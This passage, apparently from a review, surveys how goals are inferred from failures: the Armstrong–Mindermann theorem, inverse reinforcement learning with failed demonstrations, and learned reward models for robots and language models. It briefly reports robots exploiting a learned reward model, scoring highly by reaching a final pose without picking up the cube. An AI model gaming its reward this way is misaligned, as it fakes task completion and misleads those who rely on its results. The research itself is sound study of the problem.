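| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS, a small model with downloadable weights, did best among the language models. OpenAI's leading model at the time of the tests was GPT-5.4. GPT-OSS's early lead over the conventional program is misleading because, given the first 10% of the actions, it listed an average of 4.9 goals as equally likely, compared with 1.3 for the conventional program.

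All the actions came from complete plans, and the researchers deliberately excluded incorrect ones, so these tests contain no failed plans. The models sometimes treated sequences as failures anyway. The researchers didn't tell them that actions might be missing, and gaps can make a sequence look impossible, for example when a robot puts down a block that it never picked up. Qwen 3.5 sometimes called such a sequence impossible and refused to choose a goal.

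### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

All these methods explain behaviour with two unknowns, what the agent wants and how it tries to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They call the second unknown a *planner*, which is any function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The observer knows the agent's whole policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

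Any reward function R can be part of such a pair, since a planner can return π for every input. More observations can't help, because the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Three pairs show how badly this can go. Each of them predicts everything that the person in the kitchen does.

| Planner | Reward function | What the late failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows π, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wanted nothing and acted out of habit |
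| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | He wanted to make exactly those movements, so nothing went wrong |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for any other | He disliked every movement and always does what he likes least |

These explanations are implausible, but a preference for simplicity can count against them by only a small, fixed amount. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward function. Suppose that program is 10,000 characters long for the simplest pair that fits. A short extra instruction runs that pair's planner on its reward function to produce π, and a little more code turns π into any of the three pairs in the table. If these additions total 200 characters,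 none of the three pairs needs a program longer than 10,200 characters.

The same argument applies to the reverse of a sensible explanation. Suppose a person has reward function R and planner p. A person with the opposite reward function, −R, whose planner reverses the sign of any reward before applying p, would behave identically. The reversal adds only a few characters to the explanation, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether he wanted to get the tin or avoid getting it.

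Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much more complicated than these three, because it has to specify human biases in detail. They don't prove this, but their reasons are plausible. For example, people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has yet found a simple rule for separating people's preferences from their mistakes. The main result holds even if the conjecture is false, because simplicity would then leave the sensible explanation nearly tied with the absurd ones.

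The proof assumes that the programming language can express the few operations involved briefly. Ordinary languages can, though someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest.

Requiring one planner to explain many people would rule out the first row of the table, because a planner that always returns π can't account for anyone who behaves differently. It wouldn't rule out the other two rows, since each person could have a reward function fitted to their behaviour. Evidence other than behaviour, such as what brains can compute in a given time, might rule out more, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

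The success of SIPS is compatible with the theorem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered only agents that try to reach a gem and plan a limited distance ahead, which excluded the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call restrictions like this *normative assumptions*. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and where those others went wrong. They object to the idea that an observer could learn these assumptions from behaviour, but not to making them.

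In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why this matters for a machine that is supposed to help. He describes the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do in every situation. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

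A robot that only had to predict the person in the kitchen wouldn't need to choose between the pairs, because they all make the same predictions. A robot that imitated him perfectly would walk past the stool and miss the tin. To do better, it must treat walking past the stool as a mistake and reaching for the tin as a sign of what he wanted, and it can't learn which is which by predicting him more accurately. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. He also doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

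He accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another. The keys puzzle is one such setting, and the kitchen may be another. He is concerned with decisions like how to design a city, where people disagree about what a perfectly rational person would do and may have no settled preferences to discover.

### What a success label adds

In the theorem, the observer can know the agent's whole policy but has no success labels, which are not part of a policy.

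One correctly labelled success and one correctly labelled failure are enough to eliminate all three pairs in the table. If every reward is zero, no episode is better for him than another. If he gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does, he always does as well as possible and can't fail, and if he always gets −1, he always does as badly as possible and can't succeed. The labels also show that he wasn't trying to avoid the tin, since the visit that ended with the tin was the success.

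However, any reward function that agrees with the labels is still possible, because some planner will turn it into the observed policy. The person may have wanted the tin, or a gap on the shelf where the tin had been. Without assumptions about how he plans, the observer can't use his behaviour to choose between these goals, and learns about the goal only from the labels. Comparing successes with failures therefore works without a model of the agent's planning, but depends heavily on where the labels come from.

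A judge who labels the late failure by watching it relies on the normative assumptions that behaviour can't supply, according to the theorem. Using the agent's own reaction, such as a sigh, reduces this reliance. But a sigh is also part of his policy, and the theorem allows for a person who sighs whenever he gets his way. The observer still has to assume that people sigh when they fail, although that is a much smaller assumption than a full account of how they plan.

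## Inverse reinforcement learning with failed demonstrations

Standard IRL does not use success labels. Researchers who used it usually treated failed demonstrations as noise and filtered them out. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) kept them, hoping that failures would rule out some of the many reward functions that fit a set of successes. They also noted that failures are often easy to collect. For example, everyone who learns to drive produces some, and people can label a drive as a failure even if they can't write down a reward function for driving.

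Other researchers built methods around the same time. The methods differ most in their assumptions about why an episode failed, which determine whether a failure counts for or against the behaviour in it.

### Matching the successes and moving away from the failures

Shiarlis and colleagues extended maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for the most varied policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. For each feature k, let sₖ be its average total in the successes, fₖ its average total in the failures, and μₖ its expected total under the policy. The program should make μₖ equal to sₖ and keep it away from fₖ. Simply requiring a minimum gap between μₖ and fₖ makes the problem hard to solve, so they called the gap zₖ and rewarded the program for making it large:

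maximise H + Σₖ (θₖzₖ − ½λθₖ²)
subject to μₖ = sₖ and μₖ − fₖ = zₖ for every feature k

H measures how varied the policy's choices are. θₖ sets how much each gap counts, and the term with λ stops θₖ from growing without limit. The solution takes four steps:

1. Give each constraint a multiplier, aₖ for matching the successes and bₖ for the gap from the failures. The objective becomes H + Σₖ [θₖzₖ − ½λθₖ² + aₖ(μₖ − sₖ) + bₖ(μₖ − fₖ − zₖ)].
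2. Set the derivatives with respect to θₖ and zₖ to zero. The first gives zₖ = λθₖ and the second gives θₖ = bₖ, so zₖ = λbₖ.
3. Since zₖ is the gap μₖ − fₖ, it follows that bₖ = (μₖ − fₖ)/λ.
4. The terms that still depend on the policy are H and Σₖ (aₖ + bₖ)μₖ. This is the ordinary maximum-entropy problem, with a reward weight of aₖ + bₖ on feature k.

The failure weight bₖ therefore has an exact formula, but the success weight aₖ doesn't, so the program adjusts aₖ in small steps, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. In each round, it plans a policy using the current weights, adjusts aₖ and recalculates bₖ.

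Suppose the policy averages 0.2 collisions with people per episode, the failed demonstrations average 0.9, and λ is 1. The failure weight on collisions is (0.2 − 0.9)/1 = −0.7. This lowers the reward for collisions, so the next policy should collide less. If its average falls to 0.1, the weight becomes −0.8.

The formula rewards any difference from the failures, including differences in the wrong direction. An untrained policy that collided 1.2 times per episode would get a failure weight of +0.3, which would encourage it to collide more.

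### Why the failures come in gradually

To reduce this risk, the program starts with a large λ and lowers it every round until it reaches a minimum, so the failures have almost no effect until the successes have had time to shape the policy. In the collision example, a λ of 10 would change the failure weight from −0.7 to −0.07, and a λ of 0.1 would change it to −7.

Shiarlis and colleagues reduced λ gradually for stability. The success weights change in small steps but the failure weights can jump, so the policy may swing back and forth. In their simulations, the gradual reduction made the program more stable, though it learned more slowly in two of the three scenarios.

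A large λ at the start also helps when successes and failures share features. Suppose the person always opens the cupboard, and gets the tin in every success and no failure. If an early policy opens the cupboard only 30% of the time, a λ of 1 gives that action a failure weight of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, although every success requires it. Once the policy matches the successes, that weight is 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight on getting the tin is 1 − 0 = +1. The failure weights then measure how the successes differ from the failures, much as Sadilek and Kautz's difference set does with rules.

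These weights affect the final reward less than they seem to. The policy depends only on the sum aₖ + bₖ, and the program adjusts aₖ until the policy matches the successes, which is also where ordinary maximum-entropy IRL stops. If the successes alone imply a weight of −1.5 on collisions and the failures contribute −0.7, the success weight settles at −0.8 and the total is still −1.5.

Failures can still help the program reach a solution in fewer rounds. They can also determine weights that the successes don't. For example, if nobody was in the way in any successful episode, the successes give no information about how bad a collision is.

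### Failures that come from a different reward

In the first simulation, a robot moves through a grid towards a target while an obstacle drifts across its path. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote one reward function for a successful demonstrator and another for a failing one, then generated episodes from each.

| Scenario | The successful demonstrator wants to | The failing demonstrator wants to | Result compared with ordinary IRL |
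|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | reach the target and avoid the obstacle | hit the obstacle | Better at the intended task, with a similar score on the failing demonstrator's reward |
| Overlapping | reach the target and avoid the obstacle | hit the obstacle and reach the target | Better at the intended task, although the failures discouraged reaching the target |
| Complementary | reach the target | hit the obstacle | Better at the intended task, with fewer collisions than even the successes |

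These comparisons come from 20 runs of 60 rounds each. In the contrasting scenario, the new method kept its lead when the successes started from 2,000 different positions and the failures from only five. With so many successes, the failures should have added little information, so much of the method's lead probably came from learning faster. Ordinary IRL might have caught up with more rounds.

The second simulation was of a factory in which an agent cleans, paints and joins two parts, A and B. The successful demonstrator gets a reward of 0.4 for joining the parts and smaller rewards for cleaning and painting. The failing demonstrator gets 1 for cleaning part A, 0.4 for painting it and −2 for joining the parts. The new method again did better than ordinary IRL and came very close to the successful demonstrator's performance.

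In the third test, an expert drove a telepresence robot towards someone to talk to while avoiding another person, producing 47 episodes. For safety, the researchers used a simulator to produce 59 failures, in which they deliberately broke social norms by driving the robot into people, following them or parking next to them.

Nobody knew the true reward function for polite driving, so Shiarlis and colleagues used ordinary IRL to learn one reward from the successes and another from the failures. They treated these as the true rewards and generated new episodes from them for the test. The new method did substantially better than ordinary IRL on the polite reward and about the same on the rude one, so imitating good behaviour was apparently enough to avoid bad behaviour.

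All these failures are negative demonstrations, produced to show what not to do. The simulated demonstrator that hits the obstacle is good at getting what it wants, as was whoever drove the robot into people. Shiarlis and colleagues themselves describe the two rewards learned from the robot data as two separate agents. Their results show that a program can learn from an agent with different aims, but not what it would learn from someone who tried to drive politely and bumped into a person by accident.

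Lee, Choi and Oh (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, made the assumption of different aims explicit. They give each demonstrator a *proficiency* between −1 and +1, which somebody has to supply. An expert has a proficiency of +1, and a demonstrator at −1 pursues exactly the opposite reward. For proficiencies l₁ and l₂, the correlation between two demonstrators' rewards is

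cos( (π/2) · |l₁ − l₂| )

This gives a correlation of −1 between an expert and a fully negative demonstrator. At a proficiency of 0, the correlation is zero, so the demonstrator's behaviour provides no information about what the expert wants.

They tested the method on a grid of 1,024 squares, where rewards depended on the colours of nearby objects, and measured how far the learned policy fell short of the best one. With 160 demonstrations, 30% of them negative, the average shortfall was 0.12. A similar method that used only positive demonstrations had a shortfall of 0.17 with 320 demonstrations. But too many negative demonstrations could increase the shortfall. With 80 demonstrations, half of them negative, it was 0.43, compared with 0.29 for 80 positive ones.

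Lee and colleagues objected to the work of Shiarlis and colleagues because a failed demonstration can contain desirable behaviour. The objection is fair, but Lee and colleagues' own proficiency scale measures how closely a demonstrator's aims agree with the expert's, not the demonstrator's skill. It is therefore a poor fit for a clumsy person who wants what the expert wants. At a proficiency of 0.5, that person's reward has a correlation of only 0.71 with the expert's.

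### What happens to a near miss

Suppose the failures are sincere. In each success the person opens the cupboard, reaches once and gets the tin. In each failure he opens it and reaches three times without getting the tin. If λ is 1 and the policy matches the successes, the method of Shiarlis and colleagues produces these failure weights:

| Feature | Successes | Failures | Failure weight |
|---|---|---|---|
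| Door opened | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reaches | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Tin in hand | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The method correctly favours getting the tin, but it also penalises reaching, even though the repeated reaches are the best evidence in the failed episodes that he wanted the tin. The success weight can cancel this penalty, but then the method learns nothing about reaching from the near misses.

Without successful demonstrations to match, the method could only learn to act differently from the failed ones. Most of Meltzoff's toddlers pulled the dumbbell apart after watching an adult try and fail, but a program that learned only to act differently from the adult might never touch it.

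### Learning from failed attempts alone

Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, cite Meltzoff's experiment and try to give a robot a similar ability. They assume that the person demonstrating the task is trying to do it and is nearly right, so the robot should try something close to each attempt without repeating it exactly. They also assume that the person is confident about the parts of the movement that stay the same across attempts, so the robot should explore mainly where the attempts vary.

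In one task, the robot had to knock a foam block upright from below, hard enough to stand it up but not so hard that it toppled over. In the other, it had to launch a ball into a basket with a catapult. A person guided the robot's arm through two failed attempts at each task. The program then modelled how fast the arm had moved at each position, using what Grollman and Billard call a *donut distribution*:

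D(x) = 2·N(x; wide) − N(x; narrow)

N is a normal distribution, and both curves are centred on the average of the person's speeds. Subtracting the narrow curve from the wide one makes a dip at that average. The dip is deep where the person's speeds varied a lot, and the most likely speeds are then far from the average. It almost disappears where the speeds varied little, and the robot copies the person.

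The robot needed an average of 4.2 attempts to succeed with the block and 6.7 with the ball, which is impressive given that it had never seen either task done. But the program controlled only one joint, and Grollman and Billard used just ten sets of failures for the block and three for the ball. The dip could also be in the wrong place. If one attempt was too slow and the other too fast, the right speed might be near the average, where the program is least likely to search.

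In harder tests, people chose up to four settings, such as the speed and angle of a golf shot, and the program searched for settings that worked. The best method overall ignored most of the failures and searched near the person's last attempt. Starting from one person's failures, it needed 335 attempts on average, compared with 6,547 for a method that avoided every failed attempt. Starting from another person's failures, it needed 198, compared with 59 for the method that avoided them. Grollman and Billard concluded that people get better as they practise, so a later failure is a better guide than an earlier one.

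In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard (2013) later used the approach to teach a robot ping pong. The robot learned faster from people's failures than from a random strategy, especially when there were more settings to choose.

These robots learn a way of moving, not a reward function. The program never infers that the block should stand on end, so somebody or something else has to recognise success and stop the search. The failures indicate roughly where the robot should search, which helps it learn the skill but doesn't show an observer what the person wanted.

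### Grasps that go wrong at the end

Xie, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also study sincere failures, but they do infer a reward. People in virtual reality steered a simulated robot's gripper towards a box or a mug, and a physics program computed whether each grasp held. The researchers noticed that failed grasps looked much like successful ones until the last few steps, when the fingers landed slightly off a stable position. They assume that people had the same aim in both cases and went wrong only at a few critical points.

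Their method turns each choice into a constraint on the reward weights. Suppose the person in the kitchen can reach carefully, with a 90% chance of getting the tin and two units of effort, or grab quickly, with a 40% chance and one unit. Reaching carefully is the better choice if

0.5 · (weight on the tin) + 1 · (weight on effort) ≥ 0

The reward for the tin must be at least twice the penalty for a unit of effort. On a graph of the two weights, the points that satisfy this inequality fill one side of a line, a region called a *half-space*. A quick grab would give the opposite half-space.

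The program computes which half-spaces a candidate reward's policy implies in the situations people faced. The reward scores well if these half-spaces resemble those from the successes and differ from those from the failures. Where the successes and failures went the same way, the two comparisons should roughly cancel, so the score should depend mainly on the final steps. The program adds this score to ordinary Bayesian IRL. In a second version, the program uses Bayesian IRL alone if the candidate resembles the failures more than the successes.

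Xie and colleagues collected 87 successes and 33 failures with the box, and 76 successes and 44 failures with the mug. They measured the difference between the rewards earned by the robot's grasps and those earned by people's successful grasps. When a third of the training episodes were failures, the second version had an error of 0.72% for the box and 2.44% for the mug. Bayesian IRL, which used only the successes, had errors of 7.15% and 8.42%. An older method that also used failures had errors of 1.15% and 5.19%.

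The researchers had to write the reward function for this comparison themselves. It was highest in the region where successful grasps had ended, so the scores mainly measure how closely the robot imitated those grasps. They didn't report how often the robot's own grasps held.

### What current methods keep

Newer methods have replaced all four of these, but they keep the idea of imitating successes while moving away from failures.

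Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, minimise

KL(policy ‖ good) − α · KL(policy ‖ bad)

where KL measures how much the states and actions under the policy differ from those in the good or bad data. They prove that the problem is convex if α is at most 1, so a program can't get stuck on a solution that is only the best of its neighbours. Like a large λ, a small α keeps the failures from overpowering the successes. Over 18 sets of simulated robot data, the method's average score was 94.1 with the bad demonstrations and 78.8 without them, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert about 100. Most of the bad demonstrations came from random or less capable behaviour, not from agents with the opposite aim.

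Some researchers still assume that failing demonstrators want the opposite of the intended goal. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, made negative demonstrations by training agents on the true reward with its sign reversed. Their program learns a reward that ranks negative demonstrations below the learning agent's own behaviour and positive demonstrations above it. For a task with a cliff, they had to stop ranking negative demonstrations below the agent's behaviour, because an untrained agent could behave just as badly. Replacing some positive demonstrations with negative ones raised the average score on that task from 580 to 883, though the results were noisy. It lowered the score on the other three tasks, in one case from 5,020 to 2,870.

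Researchers now learn from the separate parts of a sincere failure instead of treating the whole episode as something to avoid. *CARF* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a program on successes to estimate how much progress each short stretch of movement makes. A robot then imitates the stretches of a failed episode that make good progress, avoids those that make none and ignores the unclear ones. In the kitchen example, it would copy walking to the cupboard and opening the door but avoid the bad reach. To keep training stable, the method stops pushing the robot's policy away from a bad stretch once the policy fits that stretch less well than the good ones. The real-world failures were mistakes people made while operating the robot, and the method did better than imitating successes alone.

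Even a well-divided failure doesn't show which actions would have worked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, therefore find a similar moment in a successful episode and use it to suggest alternative actions. A second program, trained on videos of people, predicts where each action would lead, and the robot trains on the most promising one. Across seven real tasks, the robot succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 40% for a robot that only copied the original demonstrations. The method makes no correction if no successful moment is similar enough, so it learns most from failures that came close to succeeding.

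## Failures in learned reward models and video

Neural networks can learn from successes and failures without anyone writing rules or choosing features. A network takes in images or text, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This saves a lot of work, but it is often hard to tell what the network has learned.

A learned reward model may be a *success detector*, which reports whether an episode meets a condition somebody chose, or a *progress measure*, which estimates how much of a task is complete. Or it may have learned what a particular agent wants. All three would give a high score when the person in the kitchen gets the tin. When the door is open but the tin is still on the shelf, a progress measure should give a middling score and a success detector a low one. If the person only wanted the door open, both would still score the visit as incomplete,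 while a program that had inferred his goal would count it as a success.

### Videos of things going wrong

Epstein and Vondrick (2020) based *Learning Goals from Failure* on research into how young children learn about goals. They used Oops!, a collection of videos in which people start doing something and it goes wrong. Each video is marked at the moment when the action stops being intentional. In one example, a man accidentally spills his groceries while trying to do something else.

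Their network turns each one-second clip into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list based on the other clips. It learned from two tasks, neither of which was defined in terms of goals. One was to work out whether the marked moment came before, during or after a given clip. The other was to detect whether the researchers had swapped two parts of a video or spliced in part of another.

To see whether the network had learned about goals anyway, Epstein and Vondrick paid online workers to describe the goal and what went wrong in several thousand videos. They reduced each description to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game". They then froze the network and trained a simple decoder to predict these words from its output. The correct words described the goal for clips before the failure and the mishap for clips after it.

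The network correctly classified 77.9% of clips as before, during or after the marked moment of failure, compared with 64.0% for a network that had first trained on Kinetics, a large set of labelled videos of mostly successful actions. Guessing would give 33.3%.

It did much worse at predicting the descriptions. The decoder's first guess was right for 36.3% of words on average, and it got all three words right 3.3% of the time. It got 30.0% of words right with the Kinetics network and 30.4% with random features, presumably because a few words are very common. These scores also mix goals with mishaps, so they don't show how often the decoder identified the goal.

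Epstein and Vondrick conclude that failures are crucial for learning about goals, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failures. Their network was trained on Oops! videos, unlike the frozen Kinetics network. A simpler network that used the same failure labels scored 33.5%, so some of the gain comes from the network's design. A better test would be to train the same network on the same videos with the failures cut out.

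They also tried to recover the goal from the failed part of a video, using a method they call "action auto-correct". A program changes the numbers that represent the failed clips in small steps until the network classifies the clips as intentional. It penalises changes that make the clips fit less well with the rest of the video. After this correction, the goal was among the decoder's top five predictions 1.6 percentage points more often, and the mishap 3.3 points less often.

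The effect is small but in the right direction. However, the method searches for a nearby action that seems deliberate, which may not be what the person wanted. If someone reaches for a tin and misses, it could correct the action to deliberately touching the shelf. The network is basically a failure detector whose internal numbers contain some information about goals, and people who had watched the videos supplied the words for those goals.

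### Robots that learn from their own failures

A robot that earns a reward only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance. Researchers therefore train a *reward model*, a network that scores every step. One way is to train it on videos of successes to give later frames higher scores. *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (Biza, Weng et al., 2024) reports that robots can exploit such a model. In one case, the model gave a high score to an arm that had reached the right final pose without picking up the cube.

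Their method, Goal-Contrastive Rewards, also uses the robot's recent failures. Let S be the similarity between two images as the network encodes them. The network minimises

L = L_time − ω₁S(g, g′) + ω₂S(g, b)

where L_time is the part that makes scores rise through a successful video, g and g′ are final images from successes, and b is an image from near the end of a failed episode. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ set how much each comparison counts. The network therefore learns to encode successful endings alike and failed endings differently. Whenever the robot finds a new way to get a high score without doing the task, the failed episode becomes a training example.

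The robot's extra reward at each step is the change in the current image's similarity to the goal image. Apart from a missing discount factor, this is potential shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. The method therefore learns to measure progress, and a separate success detector provides the goal. For the task of opening a kettle, for example, the researchers had GPT-4 vision answer a yes-or-no question about the image.

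Real robots using this method learned to open a drawer, pick up a soft toy and open a kettle in about one to two hours per task. They failed when rewarded only for finishing the task. Across runs, they learned four different ways to open the drawer, whereas a method that also learned from demonstrated actions always produced the same grasp. This suggests that this method's reward depended on the result rather than on a particular movement.

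Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, concentrate on *trap states*, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, as when a robot has pushed an object off the table. They treat the end of every failed episode as a trap, and assume that later states are more likely to be traps. A state at step t of an episode with T steps gets the label w(t) in a success and −w(t) in a failure, where

w(t) = 1 − (1 − (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1))^t

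A larger α concentrates more of the weight at the end. A network then learns to predict the label from the state, and if a state has several labels, the best prediction is their average. The table applies this to the kitchen with α = 1 and T = 3. In the late failure, the door is open at step 2, and the person is still standing there empty-handed at step 3.

| State | Label in the success | Labels in the late failure | Average |
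|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the cupboard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the cupboard, door shut | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Door open, hand empty | 0.56 | −0.56 and −1 | −0.33 |
| Holding the tin | 1 | none | 1 |

The tin correctly gets the highest score. But the open door gets a negative score, although the person has to open it to get the tin. Opening it doesn't trap him either, since he could still fetch a stool.

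TW-CRL had the highest average score on seven of eight simulated tasks and almost tied for first on the eighth. In a maze with traps, it scored 253, compared with 196 for the next best method, and found a shortcut that none of the 35 demonstrations had used. Training on both successes and failures worked better than training on either alone.

Li and colleagues also moved the goal, which was in one square of the maze in the demonstrations. When it could appear in any of 13 squares, the score fell only to 221. This doesn't necessarily show that the program had learned the goal and not just its location, because the program kept training on new episodes with the goal in its new places, and the success labels still indicated where it was.

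The method needs even more information when a task has no clear end. For such tasks, Li and colleagues count an episode as a success if its total reward is above a threshold, which requires the reward function that IRL is supposed to find.

Time-based labels can also reflect how long an agent has spent on a task rather than how much it has done. If the person stood at the shut cupboard for most of a successful visit, that state would get a high label. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing each task into stages and marking errors such as dropped objects. Its progress target rises through each stage, falls during an error and rises again afterwards. All 3,156 episodes end in success, so a single success-or-failure label per episode would miss every error.

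### Describing what went wrong

In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 simulated robot episodes, including 85,969 failures, across 85 tasks. A robot policy attempted each task on its own, so the failures are failed attempts rather than negative demonstrations, at least if the policy can be said to pursue the task it was given.

Labels for 29,500 episodes also give the time and kind of each failure, the condition it left unmet and whether the robot recovered. The 36 kinds of failure include losing a grip and picking up the wrong object. Google's Gemini drafted the labels, and its choices matched a human reference 82.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% agreement between two people.

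Their reward model separately predicts progress, final success and the details of any failure. Progress is the average share of steps completed in each phase of the task, and it falls if the robot undoes a step. The researchers then used different rewards to train a robot policy further on five tasks, and tested each version in 100 scenes per task.

| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 38.0% |
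| Predicted success at the end | 38.6% |
| Predicted progress and success | 40.0% |
| The simulator's own success signal | 40.8% |
| Predicted progress and success, with penalties for specific failures | 50.6% |

The network behind the second row was trained on 118,354 episodes and recognised success with about 98% accuracy, but the policy barely improved. Penalties for specific failures helped much more, perhaps because they identify which part of an episode to change. However, two of the five tasks account for most of the gain over the simulator's signal, and the researchers trained the policies with only one random seed.

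The model predicts progress and success separately, so we can see where they disagree. In one episode, the simulator registered success while the robot was still holding a piece of bread it was supposed to put in a pan, and progress was two thirds. In another, the robot put two blocks side by side but never stacked them, so progress was 0.75 and the episode was a failure. In a third, the robot dropped a microphone after handing it over, and progress fell from 1 to 0.

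The reward model receives the task instruction along with the images, so none of these outputs is an inferred goal. If the robot were pursuing a different goal and achieved it, the model would report a failure.

### Which failures help most

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failures for training a reward model:

- An operator guides the robot's arm through a deliberate failure, and the robot replays the movement.
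- A robot policy attempts the task and fails.
- A person deliberately fails at the task by hand.
- A program spoils a successful episode in a simulated copy of the scene.

Only the second source consists of failed attempts. The deliberate failures are negative demonstrations, and the simulated ones are successes that a program has altered.

The researchers used each source to adapt an existing reward model, Robometer, and then used the adapted models to train a real robot on three tasks. They tested each version 20 times per task. The robot's average success rate was 40% with the original reward model and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted ones. The operator's deliberate failures gave the best result, with 44 successes in 60 trials, but the worst adapted model had 36, and the difference could be due to chance.

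They also checked the reward models against people's ratings of 250 other episodes. With five examples per task, the operator's failures again helped most. Videos of people failing came second, ahead of the robot's own failures, even though a hand doesn't look like a robot gripper. Ten of the robot's own episodes per task were about as useful as five from the operator, but twenty made the reward model worse than it had been at the start. Larger sets also meant longer training, which may have caused the decline instead of the extra data.

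Sincere failures therefore have no clear advantage for training a reward model. This makes sense, because the model is already given the task, and its training examples need to cover the ways the task can go wrong. An operator can choose those examples, whereas a policy may keep making the same mistake. Sincere failures are more useful to an observer trying to infer a goal, because an operator who fails on purpose is not trying to do the task.

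The original reward model also failed to separate conditions that always occur together. In the cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the model gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved any. Training with this reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues describe the model as rewarding the scene rather than the task. An observer can test for this by showing the model a scene that looks finished but in which the robot has done nothing.

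A reward's agreement with people's ratings was only loosely related to how well it worked on the robot. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation was 0.40 for ranking episodes and 0.24 for detecting success, and neither was statistically significant. The ratings did reveal the bad reward for stacking cups.

### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer or that a program standing in for them scores highly. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to infer that reward from the trained model. They give the same prompts to a model before and after training, and treat the trained model's response as the preferred one in each pair.

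The inferred reward of a response o is R(o) = θ · h(o), where h(o) is a list of numbers that a language model produces for the response and θ is a list of weights. A "failure" here is a pair of responses that the inferred reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. It is a mistake by the observer's program, not an agent's failed attempt. Where labels are available, the program also counts a toxic response with a positive score or a harmless one with a negative score as a failure.

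The program adds a second set of weights and trains them only on failures. It requires a larger gap between the two responses in failed pairs than in other pairs. It handles obvious errors before near-ties, and gradually reduces the influence of failures to avoid fitting noise.

Patel and colleagues tested this on models trained to be less toxic. The training reward came from a known toxicity classifier, so they could compare the inferred reward with the real one. They report that their method came closer to the real reward than standard IRL did. When they used the inferred reward to train a model again, toxicity fell almost as much as it had with the classifier.

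They also prove that the larger required gap always rules out some reward functions that fit the original pairs. This result is limited because a reward function that ranks a pair correctly by even a tiny amount can meet the requirement if all its weights are multiplied by a large enough number, which doesn't change its rankings. Unless something limits the size of the weights, the requirement mostly restricts the scale of the reward, which is arbitrary. The program does penalise large weights in the second set, so the requirement may restrict more than the scale in practice. But some responses may really be about equally good, and forcing a gap between them would make the inferred reward less accurate.

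This system comes closest of all these to inferring a goal, because it starts from a model's behaviour and looks for the reward that shaped it. But it could pick up any consistent difference between the two models. If training made responses shorter as well as more polite, the inferred reward might favour short ones. Scoring long, polite responses against short, rude ones would help show whether it favours politeness or brevity.

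### When failures improve on successes alone

The simplest way to use success labels is to train a model further on its successes and discard the rest. *Contrastive training* also uses the failures, by making successful responses more likely than failed ones. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) work out when combining the two beats training on successes alone. Neither method infers a goal, because the labels already determine what counts as success and the training produces a policy.

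Suppose a person in the kitchen reaches carefully half the time and grabs quickly the other half. A careful reach gets the tin 90% of the time and a quick grab 40%, so he succeeds in 65% of attempts. Careful reaches make up 69% of his successes, and quick grabs make up the other 31%. A robot that learns to match those successes will therefore still grab quickly 31% of the time, and it will succeed in 74.6% of attempts.

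The failures contain information that this robot ignores, since 86% of them are quick grabs. The combined method minimises the average of

max(0, δ + ln π(a₋) − ln π(a₊)) − λ ln π(a₊)

where π(a) is the probability that the robot takes action a, a₊ is an action from a success and a₋ is one from a failure. The margin δ sets how much more likely the successful action should be, and λ sets how much weight goes on imitating successes. With δ = 2 and λ = 5, the robot would reach carefully 80% of the time, and its success rate would also be about 80%.

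With a margin of zero, adding the failures lowers the robot's success rate to 74.2%, just below the result from successes alone. Once a careful reach is more likely than a quick grab, pairs in which the careful reach succeeded and the quick grab failed have no further effect. The remaining pairs, in which a quick grab happened to work and a careful reach happened to fail, push the robot towards grabbing.

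Sarangi and Sinha prove that, for a single decision, the combined method is at least as good as training on successes alone if δ and λ are both large enough. It is strictly better if the actions that sometimes succeed have different success rates. They also give examples in which a small margin makes the combined method worse.

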